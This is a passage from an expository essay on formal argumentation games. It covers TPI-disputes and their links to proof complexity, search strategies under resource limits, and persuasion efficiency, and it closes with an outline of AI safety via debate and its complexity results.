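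| Commitments | The claim and the arguments the proponent has used to defend it | The claim |
| Indefensible sets | Sets of commitments that the proponent has had to give up | None |

There are three types of move:

- **COUNTER.** Either player attacks the current argument with an argument available to them. If the proponent does this, the new argument joins the commitments, and the opponent can no longer use anything it attacks. The proponent may not assemble commitments that include a set already recorded as indefensible.
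- **BACKUP.** An opponent who cannot attack the current argument goes back to the most recent of the proponent's arguments that they can attack in a new way, and attacks it.
- **RETRACT.** A proponent who cannot answer the current argument gives up every commitment except the claim. The abandoned set goes on the record as indefensible, and the dispute starts again from the claim.

A player with no legal move loses. The proponent can retract only if they have commitments besides the claim, so they lose if they cannot answer the first attack after a restart.

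Going back works differently for the two players because they have different tasks. Caminada's *Preferred Semantics as Socratic Discussion* compares the opponent to Socrates, who questioned people until they contradicted themselves. Someone who accepts an argument has to reject all of its attackers, but the opponent can ask about only one attacker at a time, so the opponent needs to return to earlier arguments with further questions. The opponent does not need to repeat a question, because the proponent has already answered it. The proponent keeps all their commitments when the opponent goes back, since the answers have to be acceptable together.

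A proponent who gets stuck has learned that their commitments cannot all belong to one admissible set, but not which ones cause the problem. They therefore retract every commitment except the claim and avoid that combination in future. The opponent can then repeat earlier attacks, because the proponent has withdrawn the answers to them.

Dunne and Bench-Capon considered letting the proponent resume from a later point instead of returning all the way to the claim, but this would not help much. The players can rebuild any earlier position by repeating the moves that led to it, and there are never more of these moves than there are arguments in the framework.

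### How one poor reply doubles the length

Dunne and Bench-Capon's first example has six arguments, which they identify only by letters. The following arguments have the same structure:

- **Trip:** Maria can go to the conference, because she has an invitation.
- **Flight:** She cannot go, because her salary does not cover the flight.
- **Hotel:** She cannot go, because her salary does not cover the hotel.
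- **Employer:** Her salary need not cover the flight, because her employer will pay for it.
- **Savings for flight:** Her salary need not cover the flight, because she can use her savings.
- **Savings for hotel:** Her salary need not cover the hotel, because she can use her savings.

Maria's savings cover the flight or the hotel but not both, so the last two arguments attack each other. The disputed claim is that she can go.

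With best play, the dispute takes four moves. The opponent attacks with Flight, and the proponent answers with Employer. Nothing attacks Employer, so the opponent returns to the claim and attacks it with Hotel. The proponent answers with Savings for hotel. Only Savings for flight attacks Savings for hotel, but the opponent may not use it because Savings for hotel attacks it in return, so the opponent has no move left and loses.

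If the proponent answers Flight with Savings for flight instead, the dispute takes eight moves.

| Move | Player | What the player does | Commitments besides the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opponent | COUNTER with Flight | None |
| 2 | Proponent | COUNTER with Savings for flight | Savings for flight |
| 3 | Opponent | BACKUP to the claim, with Hotel | Savings for flight |
| 4 | Proponent | RETRACT | None |
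| 5 | Opponent | COUNTER with Flight | None |
| 6 | Proponent | COUNTER with Employer | Employer |
| 7 | Opponent | BACKUP to the claim, with Hotel | Employer |
| 8 | Proponent | COUNTER with Savings for hotel | Employer, Savings for hotel |

At move 4, the only possible answer to Hotel is that Maria can use her savings, but the proponent has already committed them to the flight. The record now lists the claim together with Savings for flight as indefensible, so at move 6 the proponent cannot use Savings for flight again and has to use Employer.

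If the opponent starts with Hotel, the proponent cannot make the mistake. The proponent's only answer is Savings for hotel, which leaves Employer as the only answer to Flight. So the opponent can also affect the length of the dispute, although the proponent wins either way.

### Why every completed dispute has the same winner

In the grounded game, the proponent could lose a dispute over a good claim by choosing the wrong reply. This cannot happen in a completed TPI-dispute. Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that all completed TPI-disputes over the same claim in the same framework have the same winner.

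The proof depends on the fact that no admissible set contains a set recorded as indefensible. If an admissible set contained the first set of commitments the proponent retracts, it would also contain an answer to the attack that forced the retraction. This answer would not conflict with the commitments, so the proponent could have played it instead of retracting.

For later retractions, the only other possible obstacle is that the answer might complete a set already on the record. The admissible set would then contain that earlier set too, which we have just seen is impossible. Repeating this reasoning for each retraction in turn covers the whole record.

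If the claim is defensible, the proponent cannot lose, because an unanswerable attack on the claim alone would mean that no admissible set contains it. The dispute must also end, since each retraction adds a new set to the record and a finite framework has only finitely many sets. The opponent must therefore eventually run out of moves.

Conversely, if the opponent has run out of moves, the proponent's commitments do not attack one another, and they attack everything that attacks them. They therefore form an admissible set, so the claim is defensible. If a claim is not defensible, the opponent must win.

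This guarantee comes from the right to retract. In the version of the game Caminada describes in *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, a proponent who contradicts themselves loses immediately. Maria's supporter would lose after using her savings for the flight. A win in that game still proves the claim is defensible, but a loss may be due to poor play.

### The shortest successful defence

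Suppose the claim is defensible, and let *k* be the smallest number of other arguments needed to form an admissible set with it. Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that the shortest completed dispute has exactly 2*k* moves. In Maria's case, the smallest set adds Employer and Savings for hotel, so *k* = 2 and the dispute takes four moves.

At most 2*k* moves are needed because the proponent can choose one of these smallest sets and use only arguments from it. Whenever the opponent attacks a member, some member attacks the attacker, so the proponent always has an answer. Each answer is new, because the opponent may not use an argument that the commitments already attack. The proponent can therefore give at most *k* answers, each following one move by the opponent, for a total of at most 2*k* moves.

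A shorter dispute is impossible. When the opponent runs out of moves, the proponent's commitments form an admissible set, so they include at least *k* arguments besides the claim. The proponent needs a separate move for each of these arguments, and the opponent moves before each of those moves.

A proponent who knows a smallest set can therefore finish in 2*k* moves whatever the opponent does. No argument appears twice between retractions, so 2*k* is at most *N* − 1 in a framework with *N* arguments.

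The exact number of moves depends on the rules. In Caminada's version, the opening claim counts as a move, and the opponent may raise an attacker even if an earlier answer already defeats it. The shortest successful defence then takes two moves for each argument the proponent has to reject, plus one. Maria's supporter has to reject three arguments (Flight, Hotel and Savings for flight), so the defence takes seven moves.

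A short defence may still be hard to find. Deciding whether a claim belongs to an admissible set is NP-complete, and Caminada notes that in his version, even checking whether a given defence is the shortest is coNP-complete. The theorem assumes that the proponent already knows which arguments to use.

### Turning a formula into a dispute

If the claim is indefensible, the opponent has to defeat every way of defending it. Dunne and Bench-Capon measure how long this can take by turning logical formulas into argumentation frameworks. Each formula is a list of conditions, and each condition requires at least one of several statements to be true. A formula is satisfiable if its conditions can all be met at once.

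For example, suppose the host of a dinner has invited Yara and Zoe and sets four conditions:

1. Yara or Zoe comes.
2. Yara comes or Zoe stays away.
3. Yara stays away or Zoe comes.
4. Yara or Zoe stays away.

With *y* for "Yara comes" and *z* for "Zoe comes", the formula is (*y* ∨ *z*) ∧ (*y* ∨ ¬*z*) ∧ (¬*y* ∨ *z*) ∧ (¬*y* ∨ ¬*z*). The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". Each of the four possible guest lists breaks one condition. For instance, condition 4 fails if both women come, and condition 1 fails if neither comes.

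One argument in the framework for this formula is the claim that the host can meet all the conditions. Each condition is an argument that attacks this claim, as if the opponent were asking how the host will meet it. The other four arguments are that Yara comes, that Yara stays away, that Zoe comes and that Zoe stays away. Each of these attacks its opposite and the conditions it would meet. A framework for *n* variables and *m* conditions has 2*n* + *m* + 1 arguments, so this one has nine.

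To defend the claim, the proponent must answer every condition without using both a statement and its opposite. This is possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The formula for the dinner is not satisfiable, so the proponent cannot defend the claim about it, and the opponent can win as follows.

| Moves | Conditions raised and answers given | Commitments retracted besides the claim |
|---|---|---|
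| 1–6 | Condition 1: Yara comes. Condition 3: Zoe comes. Condition 4: no answer | Yara comes, Zoe comes |
| 7–10 | Condition 1: Zoe comes. Condition 2: no answer | Zoe comes |
| 11–14 | Condition 1: Yara comes. Condition 3: no answer | Yara comes |
| 15 | Condition 1: no answer | None, so the proponent loses |

At move 9, the opponent asks about condition 2. The proponent has said that Zoe comes, so the only remaining answer is that Yara comes too. But the proponent has already retracted that combination, so they must retract again. By move 15, they have separately retracted "Yara comes" and "Zoe comes", and there is no other way to meet condition 1.

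Every dispute over this dinner takes at least 15 moves. The first retraction takes at least six moves, because the proponent can answer any condition until they have committed themselves about both guests. The final attack succeeds only if the proponent has separately retracted both ways of meeting the condition. That takes at least two more retractions of four moves each, and the final attack adds one more move.

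A dispute can take longer if the opponent raises condition 4 instead of condition 2 at move 9. The proponent can then answer that Yara stays away, and the opponent has to raise condition 2 to force a retraction. That retraction rules out only the combination in which Zoe comes and Yara does not. Zoe and Yara still have to be dealt with separately, so the whole dispute takes at least 21 moves.

### From a dispute to a proof

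A successful rebuttal shows that a formula is unsatisfiable, so we can read it as a proof. Each retraction proves something about the statements the proponent has given up. In the dispute over the dinner, the results are as follows:

- If both women come, condition 4 fails.
- If Zoe comes, condition 2 or 4 fails. If Yara comes too, we already know that condition 4 fails; otherwise condition 2 fails.
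- If Yara comes, condition 2, 3 or 4 fails. If Zoe comes too, we already know that condition 2 or 4 fails; otherwise condition 3 fails.

The last attack completes the proof that the four conditions cannot all be met. Condition 1 fails if neither woman comes, and one of the other conditions fails if either does.

Dunne and Bench-Capon write these results in the sequent calculus, a proof system that Gerhard Gentzen introduced in 1935. A sequent has statements on the left and right of an arrow, and means that if every statement on the left is true, at least one on the right is true. The result for Zoe becomes {*z*} ⇒ {¬(*y* ∨ ¬*z*), ¬(¬*y* ∨ ¬*z*)}.

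One of the usual rules in this calculus is the cut rule. If we can prove that either *A* or some conclusion holds, and that *A* leads to another conclusion, the cut rule lets us infer that one of the two conclusions holds. *A* can be an intermediate result that does not appear in the theorem. Gentzen proved that anything provable with the cut rule is also provable without it, but the proof may become much longer.

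Dunne and Bench-Capon show how to turn any successful rebuttal of a formula into a proof without the cut rule. The proof has at most 2*n* + *m* more lines than the dispute has moves. It begins with 2*n* lines establishing that a statement and its opposite cannot both be true. Each retraction then adds no more lines than there were moves leading up to it. Up to *m* final lines add any conditions that the proof did not need. For the dinner example, the limit is 15 + 4 + 4 = 23 lines, and the proof they construct has 12.

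If a formula has only long proofs without the cut rule, the corresponding disputes must be long too. Alasdair Urquhart constructed a series of formulas that have fairly short proofs with the cut rule. Without it, the proofs for formulas with *n* variables need at least about 2 to the power *n*^ε lines, where ε is a fixed positive number. This eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. Dunne and Bench-Capon conclude that some indefensible claims take exponentially many moves to rebut, even if both players try to finish as quickly as possible.

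The pigeonhole principle gives a simpler example. Suppose the proponent claims that 11 guests can sit on 10 chairs without sharing. One condition for each guest requires that the guest has a chair, and one condition for each chair and pair of guests requires that the two do not share it. This makes 561 conditions and a framework of 782 arguments. Counting the guests and chairs shows that the claim is false, but the players have no move for introducing a count.

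In 1985, Armin Haken proved that the pigeonhole principle needs exponentially long proofs in resolution, another proof system. According to Dunne, resolution is more powerful than both the calculus without the cut rule and TPI-disputes. Disputes over seating plans like this one must therefore also become exponentially long as the numbers of guests and chairs increase, even though the number of arguments grows only as roughly the cube of the number of guests.

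The connection also works in the other direction. A clausal tableau is a tree-shaped proof that branches on the different ways of meeting each condition in turn, until every branch contains a contradiction. Dunne and Bench-Capon state in the 2003 version that the shortest rebuttal has at most 2*n* + 1 times as many moves as the smallest tableau has branching points. The smallest tableau for the dinner has five, so the limit is 25 moves. They conclude that TPI-disputes are about as powerful as proofs without the cut rule, and no more powerful.

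They leave open which additional moves would make disputes substantially shorter. The comparison with the cut rule suggests letting players establish an intermediate result and reuse it. Changing where the proponent resumes after retracting could not turn an exponentially long dispute into a short one.

### When the claim has to belong to every preferred extension

*Sceptical* acceptance is stricter than credulous acceptance because the argument must belong to every preferred extension. Vreeswijk and Prakken found a way to test for this with the same kind of dispute, but the test depends on a rebuttal.

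A new argument is added that only the original claim attacks. To defend it, the proponent has to accept some attacker of the original claim. If the opponent wins, no admissible set contains such an attacker.

This proves sceptical acceptance in *coherent* frameworks, where every preferred extension attacks all the arguments outside it. In such a framework, a preferred extension without the original claim would have to attack that claim, and could be used to defend the new argument. A framework is coherent if it has no cycle with an odd number of attacks, and none of the frameworks made from formulas has such a cycle. Sceptical acceptance can therefore take exponentially many moves to establish in these frameworks.

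In other frameworks, the test may give the wrong answer. If an attacker of the original claim also attacks itself, no admissible set contains that attacker. A preferred extension that does not attack it may then leave out the claim, even though the opponent can rebut the new argument. For frameworks in general, Dunne and Bench-Capon expect that a game for sceptical acceptance would sometimes need exponentially many moves, whichever player wins.

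### What is proved and what is conjectured

The exponential bound holds for TPI-disputes without any unproved assumption. Whether every other protocol has the same weakness depends on whether NP equals coNP, which is an open question.

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently, and in coNP if every "no" has one. "Short" and "efficiently" mean that the proof's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding whether a claim is defensible is in NP, because an admissible set containing the claim is a short proof of "yes". It is also NP-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in NP.

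Most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are right, some indefensible claims have no short proof that they are indefensible, whatever proof system we use. A protocol that always identifies the right winner, and whose moves a computer can check efficiently, would then need long rebuttals for some claims. If moves didn't have to be efficiently checkable, the opponent could win in one move by declaring that no admissible set contains the claim.

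Nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. If NP and coNP are equal, some other protocol could have short rebuttals for every indefensible claim, but the TPI-disputes over Urquhart's formulas would still be exponentially long. This bound does not carry over to AI debate, whose complexity depends on what its judge can check.

### What a limit on moves does to each player

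A limit of *N* − 1 moves always gives a proponent enough time to defend a defensible claim, provided they know which arguments to use. But no limit that grows as a fixed power of *N* gives an opponent enough time to rebut every indefensible claim.

If the proponent wins all unfinished disputes, a move limit can therefore protect false claims. With any limit below 15 moves, the proponent could win by claiming that the host can meet all four conditions, although checking the four possible guest lists would refute this. With enough guests and chairs, the proponent could also win under any practical limit by claiming that everyone will have their own seat. This is a serious problem for Vreeswijk's suggestion that we might accept the proponent's open arguments when a dispute is interrupted.

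If the opponent instead wins unless the proponent completes a defence in time, the proponent can never win with an indefensible claim. With a defensible claim, the proponent wins within *N* − 1 moves by using a smallest admissible set. This rule would always give the right verdict if proponents played perfectly, even though the opponent may never have time to complete a rebuttal.

The limit hurts proponents who make mistakes. The framework about Maria's trip has six arguments, so the limit would be five moves. This is enough for the four-move defence, but not for the eight moves needed after the proponent spends her savings on the flight. The proponent would then lose even though Maria can go, whereas without a limit they could correct the mistake and win.

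Giving the win to whoever spoke last is worse for both players. In the dispute over the dinner, the opponent would win if the limit were 13 moves, and the proponent would win if it were 14. Move 14 is a retraction by the proponent, and it leaves no attack unanswered only because it restarts the dispute. Someone who looked only at the current tree would see an unchallenged claim, even though the opponent wins on the next move.

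## Searching for arguments under a limit

In the shortest disputes in the previous section, the players already know which arguments to use. A reasoner with limited time has to find those arguments first, and may waste time on others that don't affect the verdict.

Loui's case for disputation assumes that resources are bounded and that search is serial, meaning that the reasoner looks for one argument at a time. He calls the control of search a partial justification of dialectic. Vreeswijk makes the stronger claim that debate is the most efficient procedure. In *The computational value of debate in defeasible reasoning*, he recommends classical debating techniques, which he says have proven their value in keeping debates within reasonable bounds. That record suggests that the techniques work, but showing that debate is the most efficient procedure also requires comparing it with the alternatives.

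### Which side to search for next

A reasoner who works alone and plays both proponent and opponent has a reason to alternate between the two sides. While the claim stands, another argument for it would not change the verdict, so the reasoner should look for an attack. Once an attack succeeds, a second attack would not change the verdict either, so the reasoner should look for an answer to the first. The current verdict therefore determines which side to search for next. Opinion-switching rules rest on the same reasoning. Extra support for the claim might become useful later, but the reasoner can wait until an attack makes it necessary.

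Agents with limited resources cannot feasibly build every argument before working out which ones to accept, according to *A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds* (van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil, 2025). No algorithm can always decide whether premises entail a conclusion in first-order logic, and even in propositional logic the problem is probably intractable. A reasoner who alternates between building and evaluating arguments still has to construct individual arguments, but can often skip many of them.

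Both of Loui's conditions matter. With unlimited resources, there is no need to skip any arguments. If several people can search at once, they may finish sooner by looking for objections and answers at the same time, even if some of the arguments they build turn out to be unnecessary.

### Counting the arguments

Suppose Nadia is considering taking the train to a meeting because it is the greenest way to get there. There are three objections: the fare is too high, the train arrives too late, and she could not work on board. Each objection has three possible answers, only one of which holds up. For the fare, she could use a discount card, charge her employer or use a voucher. The card has expired and her employer has refused to pay, but there is no argument against the voucher. Altogether there are 19 arguments: the claim, three objections, nine answers and six attacks on answers.

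If Nadia alternates, she starts with the claim and looks for an objection. She thinks of the fare, looks for an answer and finds the voucher. She finds nothing against the voucher, so the claim stands again and she looks for another objection. If she always tries the good answer first, she needs only seven arguments: the claim, three objections and three answers. Searches that find nothing also take time, so the table counts them separately.

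| Method | Arguments built | Searches that find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Build every argument first | 19 | 19 |
| Alternate, trying the good answers first | 7 | 4 |
| Alternate, trying answers in random order (average) | 13 | 7 |
| Alternate, trying the good answers last | 19 | 10 |

With the worst order, alternating doesn't reduce the number of arguments the reasoner builds, although it still avoids some fruitless searches. The same is true of a single chain, such as the earlier five arguments about Anna, where each argument has only one possible reply and the reasoner has to build them all.

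Nadia could also get by with seven arguments by listing all three objections first and then finding one good answer to each. The two methods differ if the claim fails. Suppose the voucher does not exist. If Nadia alternates and thinks of the fare first, she can reject the claim after six arguments: the claim, the objection, the two bad answers and the attacks on them. If she lists all the objections first, she needs eight. So alternation has an advantage over listing the objections first, but a smaller one than it has over building everything.

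The savings can be much greater in larger disputes. Suppose every argument has three possible replies, the dispute is five levels deep, and nothing attacks the arguments on the last level. There are 121 arguments, but a reasoner who alternates needs only 25, because the proponent needs just one answer to each attack. With seven levels, the numbers are 1,093 and 79. Adding two levels multiplies the total by about nine and the arguments needed by about three, so the number needed still grows, but more slowly than the total. Because deciding an argument's status is NP-complete in general, Vreeswijk suggests tractable algorithms that only approximate the answer.

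Some questions also require the reasoner to consider arguments unrelated to the claim. A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. If an unrelated argument attacks itself and nothing else attacks it, no stable extension exists. Van Berkel and colleagues point out that deciding whether an argument belongs to a stable extension requires accounting for all arguments. A reasoner who only follows attacks back from the claim could therefore reach the wrong answer.

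### An Argument Game and LMNOP

In *An Argument Game*, Loui and Chen (1992) designed a game to investigate protocols and strategies for disputes with limited resources. The game's rules closely match the problem of controlling search in a real program.

That program, LMNOP, produces arguments and counterarguments about legal questions from statutory rules and precedents. According to *An Argument Game*, LMNOP's two designers were an AI researcher and a computer scientist who was then an editor of the *Washington University Law Review*. They wrote it in the programming language LISP and drew heavily on HYPO, a program by Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley that produces arguments by comparing legal cases.

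The rules in LMNOP are defeasible, and the program gives priority to more specific rules. Suppose one rule bans vehicles from a park and another admits ambulances on emergency calls. Both apply to an ambulance on its way to a patient, but the second is more specific, so the argument for letting the ambulance in wins. The program can settle such a conflict without a separate argument about which rule takes priority. If neither argument is more specific, the program cannot use specificity to decide between them.

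Loui and Chen aim to investigate strategies, a more modest goal than Vreeswijk's. But strategies greatly affect efficiency, because the current opinion shows which side needs an argument but not which argument to look for.

### Which argument to try first

A reasoner working alone should generally start with the reply most likely to hold up, unless it takes much longer to construct than the others. In Nadia's case, trying the replies in a good order saves up to 12 arguments. But she may not know in advance which replies are good, and finding out may take as much work as trying them.

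The best order is easier to identify when reasons have known weights. *Efficiency in Persuasion Dialogues* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Bench-Capon, 2012) describes Bert standing outside Burger World while Wilma recommends the Thai Palace. Bert gives a weight of 6 to good quality, 2 to low prices, 2 to a licence to serve alcohol and 1 to being nearby. Each restaurant's score is the total weight of the features it has. Bert checks one feature at a time for both restaurants, and can stop when one restaurant's lead exceeds the total weight of the unchecked features.

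In the sample dialogue, Bert brings up distance and price before quality, and learns six facts before he can stop. If he had started with quality, he could have stopped after learning two facts, that the Thai Palace is good and that Burger World is not. Those facts give the Thai Palace a lead of 6, which the other three features can't overturn because they add up to only 5.

Atkinson and colleagues prove that checking the features from highest weight to lowest minimizes the expected number of steps, if Bert starts out knowing nothing and each restaurant is equally likely to have or lack each feature. With Bert's weights, this order takes about 2.2 steps on average, while the reverse order always takes four.

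To see why, suppose Bert has checked enough features to stop. If he had checked a heavier feature in place of one of them and got the same answer, the leader's advantage would be smaller by at most the difference between the two weights, while the total weight of the unchecked features would be smaller by exactly that difference. He could therefore still stop. Since both sets of answers are equally likely, choosing heavier features never reduces his chance of stopping by a given step.

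The result still holds if one restaurant starts ahead. Atkinson and colleagues also extend it to cases where Bert has uncertain beliefs about both restaurants and wants to confirm them. They say descending order remains optimal as long as his preferred restaurant is at least as likely as the other to have each feature.

This last extension is too broad. Suppose quality has a weight of 5, and price and distance each have a weight of 4. Bert knows nothing about quality, but is almost certain that Burger World is cheap and close and that the Thai Palace is neither. If he checks price and distance first, he can almost always stop after two steps, because Burger World's lead of 8 exceeds the 5 still available for quality. If he starts with quality, he can stop after two steps only about a quarter of the time. The proof sketch in fact ranks features by a combination of weight and probability, which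 can put a lighter feature first.

Arguments in a dispute don't usually have such weights, and one decisive attack can defeat any number of supporting reasons. Still, the examples suggest that a reasoner should consider both how much a point could change the verdict and how likely it is to do so.

### Saving an argument and returning to an earlier line

A lone reasoner gains nothing by saving a strong argument for later, because using it immediately may end the search. Real opponents may have reason to wait, for example if a limit on total moves would leave a late argument unanswered.

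A player may also withhold information because it would help the other side. Atkinson and colleagues distinguish *open* persuasion, in which the persuader tells the whole truth, from *partial* persuasion, in which they say only true things but may omit any that would damage their case. Wilma may know enough to persuade Bert but fail because she reveals too much. If Burger World were good, for instance, she would do better not to mention it.

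If Bert expects this, he gains little by asking Wilma about the merits of Burger World. Atkinson and colleagues recommend that he ask only about the Thai Palace and estimate for himself whatever he does not know about Burger World. He may then need more information before changing his mind, because learning that the Thai Palace is good might not be enough if Burger World could be good too. An efficient strategy for the persuader can therefore make the listener's search longer or less reliable.

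The players also have to decide when to leave one line of argument and return to another. They should leave a line if nothing further on it could change the verdict. The choice is harder when an objection still has untried answers and time is short. Suppose Nadia can build only six arguments, and she reaches that limit after trying the two bad answers about the fare, before considering whether the train arrives on time. If the late arrival is an unanswerable objection, it would have been better to start there, since one such objection is enough to reject the claim.

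But if Nadia moves on whenever an answer looks difficult, she may end up with several unsettled objections. The best time to switch depends on how likely each line of argument is to settle the claim and how long it would take, and she cannot determine either from the protocol alone.

### Remembering what has been settled

If different lines of a dispute lead to the same arguments, alternating can take far more work than building every argument once. Caminada gives an example based on the standard game for the grounded extension, in which the proponent needs a winning strategy that covers every possible attack.

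The claim in this example has two attackers, and the proponent has a different answer to each. The opponent can attack either answer with the same two further arguments. In the smallest version, the proponent defeats both of these with one final argument. That version has eight arguments, but the winning strategy has four branches and 13 entries because some arguments appear on several branches. In longer versions, the same pattern repeats before the proponent reaches the final argument.

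| Rounds of attack | Different arguments | Branches in the winning strategy | Entries in the winning strategy | Moves in Caminada's game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 13 | 16 |
| 10 | 40 | 1,024 | 4,093 | 80 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,048,576 | 4,194,301 | 160 |

The last column refers to Caminada's alternative game, which keeps a record of what the players have settled so that neither has to argue the same point again. The proponent claims that an argument has to be accepted, and the opponent replies that one of its attackers cannot be ruled out. The opponent must retract that attack after conceding an argument that defeats it, and must concede an argument after retracting every attack on it.

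In the version with eight arguments, the opponent first concedes the proponent's final argument and then retracts the two attacks it defeats. This settles the proponent's answer to one of the original attackers. When the players turn to the other attacker, the proponent gives a different answer, and the opponent concedes it immediately, having already retracted the only two attacks on it.

Each argument needs one move to introduce it and one to settle it, so the game takes 16 moves, slightly more than the 13 entries in the winning strategy. In the larger versions, the record makes a great difference. A reasoner working alone can get the same benefit by noting each argument's status and looking it up when the argument appears again.

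The proponent still has to choose arguments well in the short game. The proponent loses as soon as the players use the same argument twice in their claims and replies. Replying with the lowest-numbered suitable argument, as in the standard grounded game, avoids this, but the proponent has to work out the numbers first. The strategy is therefore better suited to explaining a known result than to finding one. Caminada has this use in mind, and gives the example of a computer that answers a doctor's objections to a recommended treatment.

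### When the players make mistakes

In a game that the players complete only once, choosing a bad answer can produce the wrong verdict, whereas a reasoner working alone can go back and try another answer and loses only time. *A Two-Phase Dialogue Game for Skeptical Preferred Semantics* (Shams and Oren, 2016) presents a test for whether a claim belongs to every preferred extension, and this problem arises in that test.

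In the first phase, the opponent tries to describe a reasonable position that does not accept the claim. The proponent asks about the claim and the arguments that directly or indirectly attack or defend it, and the opponent marks each as accepted, rejected or undecided. The marks must be consistent. For example, the opponent may mark an argument as rejected only if they mark one of its attackers as accepted.

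If the opponent succeeds, the proponent then tries to show that the opponent left too much undecided. The proponent changes an undecided argument to accepted, and the opponent asks about its undecided attackers. The proponent marks these in turn, and this continues until the opponent has no more questions. The proponent wins if all the marks are still consistent with each other.

Consider another version of the dispute about Anna, with four arguments:

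- **Calendar:** Anna was at work on Monday, because her calendar says so.
- **Ben:** She was not, because Ben was there and did not see her.
- **Carl:** Ben was not at work, because Carl saw him in town all day.
- **Dora:** Ben was not at work, because Dora saw him at the beach all day.

Carl and Dora contradict each other, but each defeats Ben, who attacks the calendar. The two preferred extensions are Carl with the calendar and Dora with the calendar. The claim belongs to both, so the proponent should win.

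The opponent's best option is to mark all four arguments as undecided. The proponent can reply by accepting the calendar. When the opponent asks about the other arguments, the proponent rejects Ben, accepts Carl and rejects Dora. These marks are consistent, so the proponent wins.

But suppose the proponent starts by accepting Carl. The opponent asks about Dora, whom the proponent rejects, and the rules then allow no further questions. Ben is still marked as undecided even though the proponent has accepted an argument that defeats him. The marks are inconsistent, so the proponent loses despite having a good claim.

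Shams and Oren correct for such mistakes by letting the players replay the game, exploring other ways to mark the arguments, until both are satisfied with the result. With a suitable strategy, this extended game gives the right answer even if the players make mistakes. The number of moves in a single game grows only in proportion to the number of arguments, but repeating the game takes more computation. Players may not be able to avoid the repetition by playing perfectly, because finding the best marks can be computationally infeasible.

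A deadline may therefore force the players to stop before they have corrected their mistakes. In Anna's case, one more game would be enough if the proponent started with the calendar. In a larger dispute, a proponent who has just lost may not know whether they chose badly or the claim was indefensible. They therefore may not know whether another game is worth the time.

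## Debate between AI systems before a judge

A player who loses a formal dispute through a mistake may be able to replay it. In AI debate, two AI systems argue about a question once, and a judge's choice settles the matter. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems on tasks that are too complicated for people to judge directly. Their protocol has five steps:

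1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and chooses a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximize its chance of winning.

The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing". The debates take place during training, and the same AI model can play both sides. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question.

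Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge deciding where to go on holiday. Of the two debaters, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first statement and sure of Alaska after Alice's reply. Irving and colleagues therefore want the debate to continue until one debater sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns.

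### Why a short debate can settle a hard question

Irving and colleagues study what debate could achieve in principle by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. They show that such a judge can decide any question in PSPACE if the debaters play optimally. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve when its memory is limited in this way but its running time is not. It includes all of NP and coNP, and probably much more.

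A small game tree shows how the judge can rely on the debaters. Suppose Alice claims that there is a train that will get Nadia to her meeting on time whatever goes wrong, as long as she responds well. Alice names a train, Bob names a problem, and Alice names a response. The judge has time to check any one combination of train, problem and response, but not all of them.

| Alice's train | Bob's problem | Result with a taxi | Result with a bus | Winner with best play |
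|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | The connecting train does not run | On time | Late | Alice |
| Early | The city centre is closed to cars | Late | On time | Alice |
| Late | The connecting train does not run | On time | Late | Alice |
| Late | The city centre is closed to cars | Late | Late | Bob |

We can find the winner by working back from the ends of the tree, as we did for the current opinion. Alice needs only one winning move on her own turn, but on Bob's turn she must be able to win whatever he does. She wins by choosing the early train, whereas the late train loses because Bob can choose the closed city centre. The claim is therefore true, and the judge checks only one of the eight combinations.

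In symbols, the claim is ∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* *H*(*x*, *y*, *z*), where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every" and *H* is the judge's check. With one statement by Alice, debate covers the problems in NP, because she can state a solution for the judge to check. Each further statement allows another alternation between "there is" and "for every". If the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's size, debate covers all of PSPACE.

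Irving and colleagues take from a textbook the result that every problem in PSPACE can be put in the form of a debate. Their example of counting primes illustrates why. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. They repeat this until a single number is left.

| Disputed range | Alice's total | Her count for the lower half | Her count for the upper half | Bob disputes |
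|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

Alice's two counts must add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one count is wrong too. Bob follows the error down to the claim that 15 is prime, which the judge can check. If Alice had said six and divided it honestly, every claim Bob could reach would have been true. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about how many numbers of up to 100 bits are prime takes only 100 rounds, even though there are about 10³⁰ such numbers.

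The same method works for any long computation that uses little memory. Alice states what the memory contains at the end and halfway through. If the final state is wrong, either the halfway state is wrong or an error occurs after it. Bob chooses a half to dispute, and they keep halving the disputed part until it is a single step, which the judge checks. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> different states, so it either finishes within about 2<sup>*m*</sup> steps or repeats itself forever. About *m* rounds of halving are therefore enough.

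Debates with such a judge can only decide problems in PSPACE, because a computer could work out who wins by exploring the tree of possible moves one path at a time, storing only the current path. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for essentially the same class of problems, a suitable debate lets the judge decide after reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's size.

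### What the argument assumes

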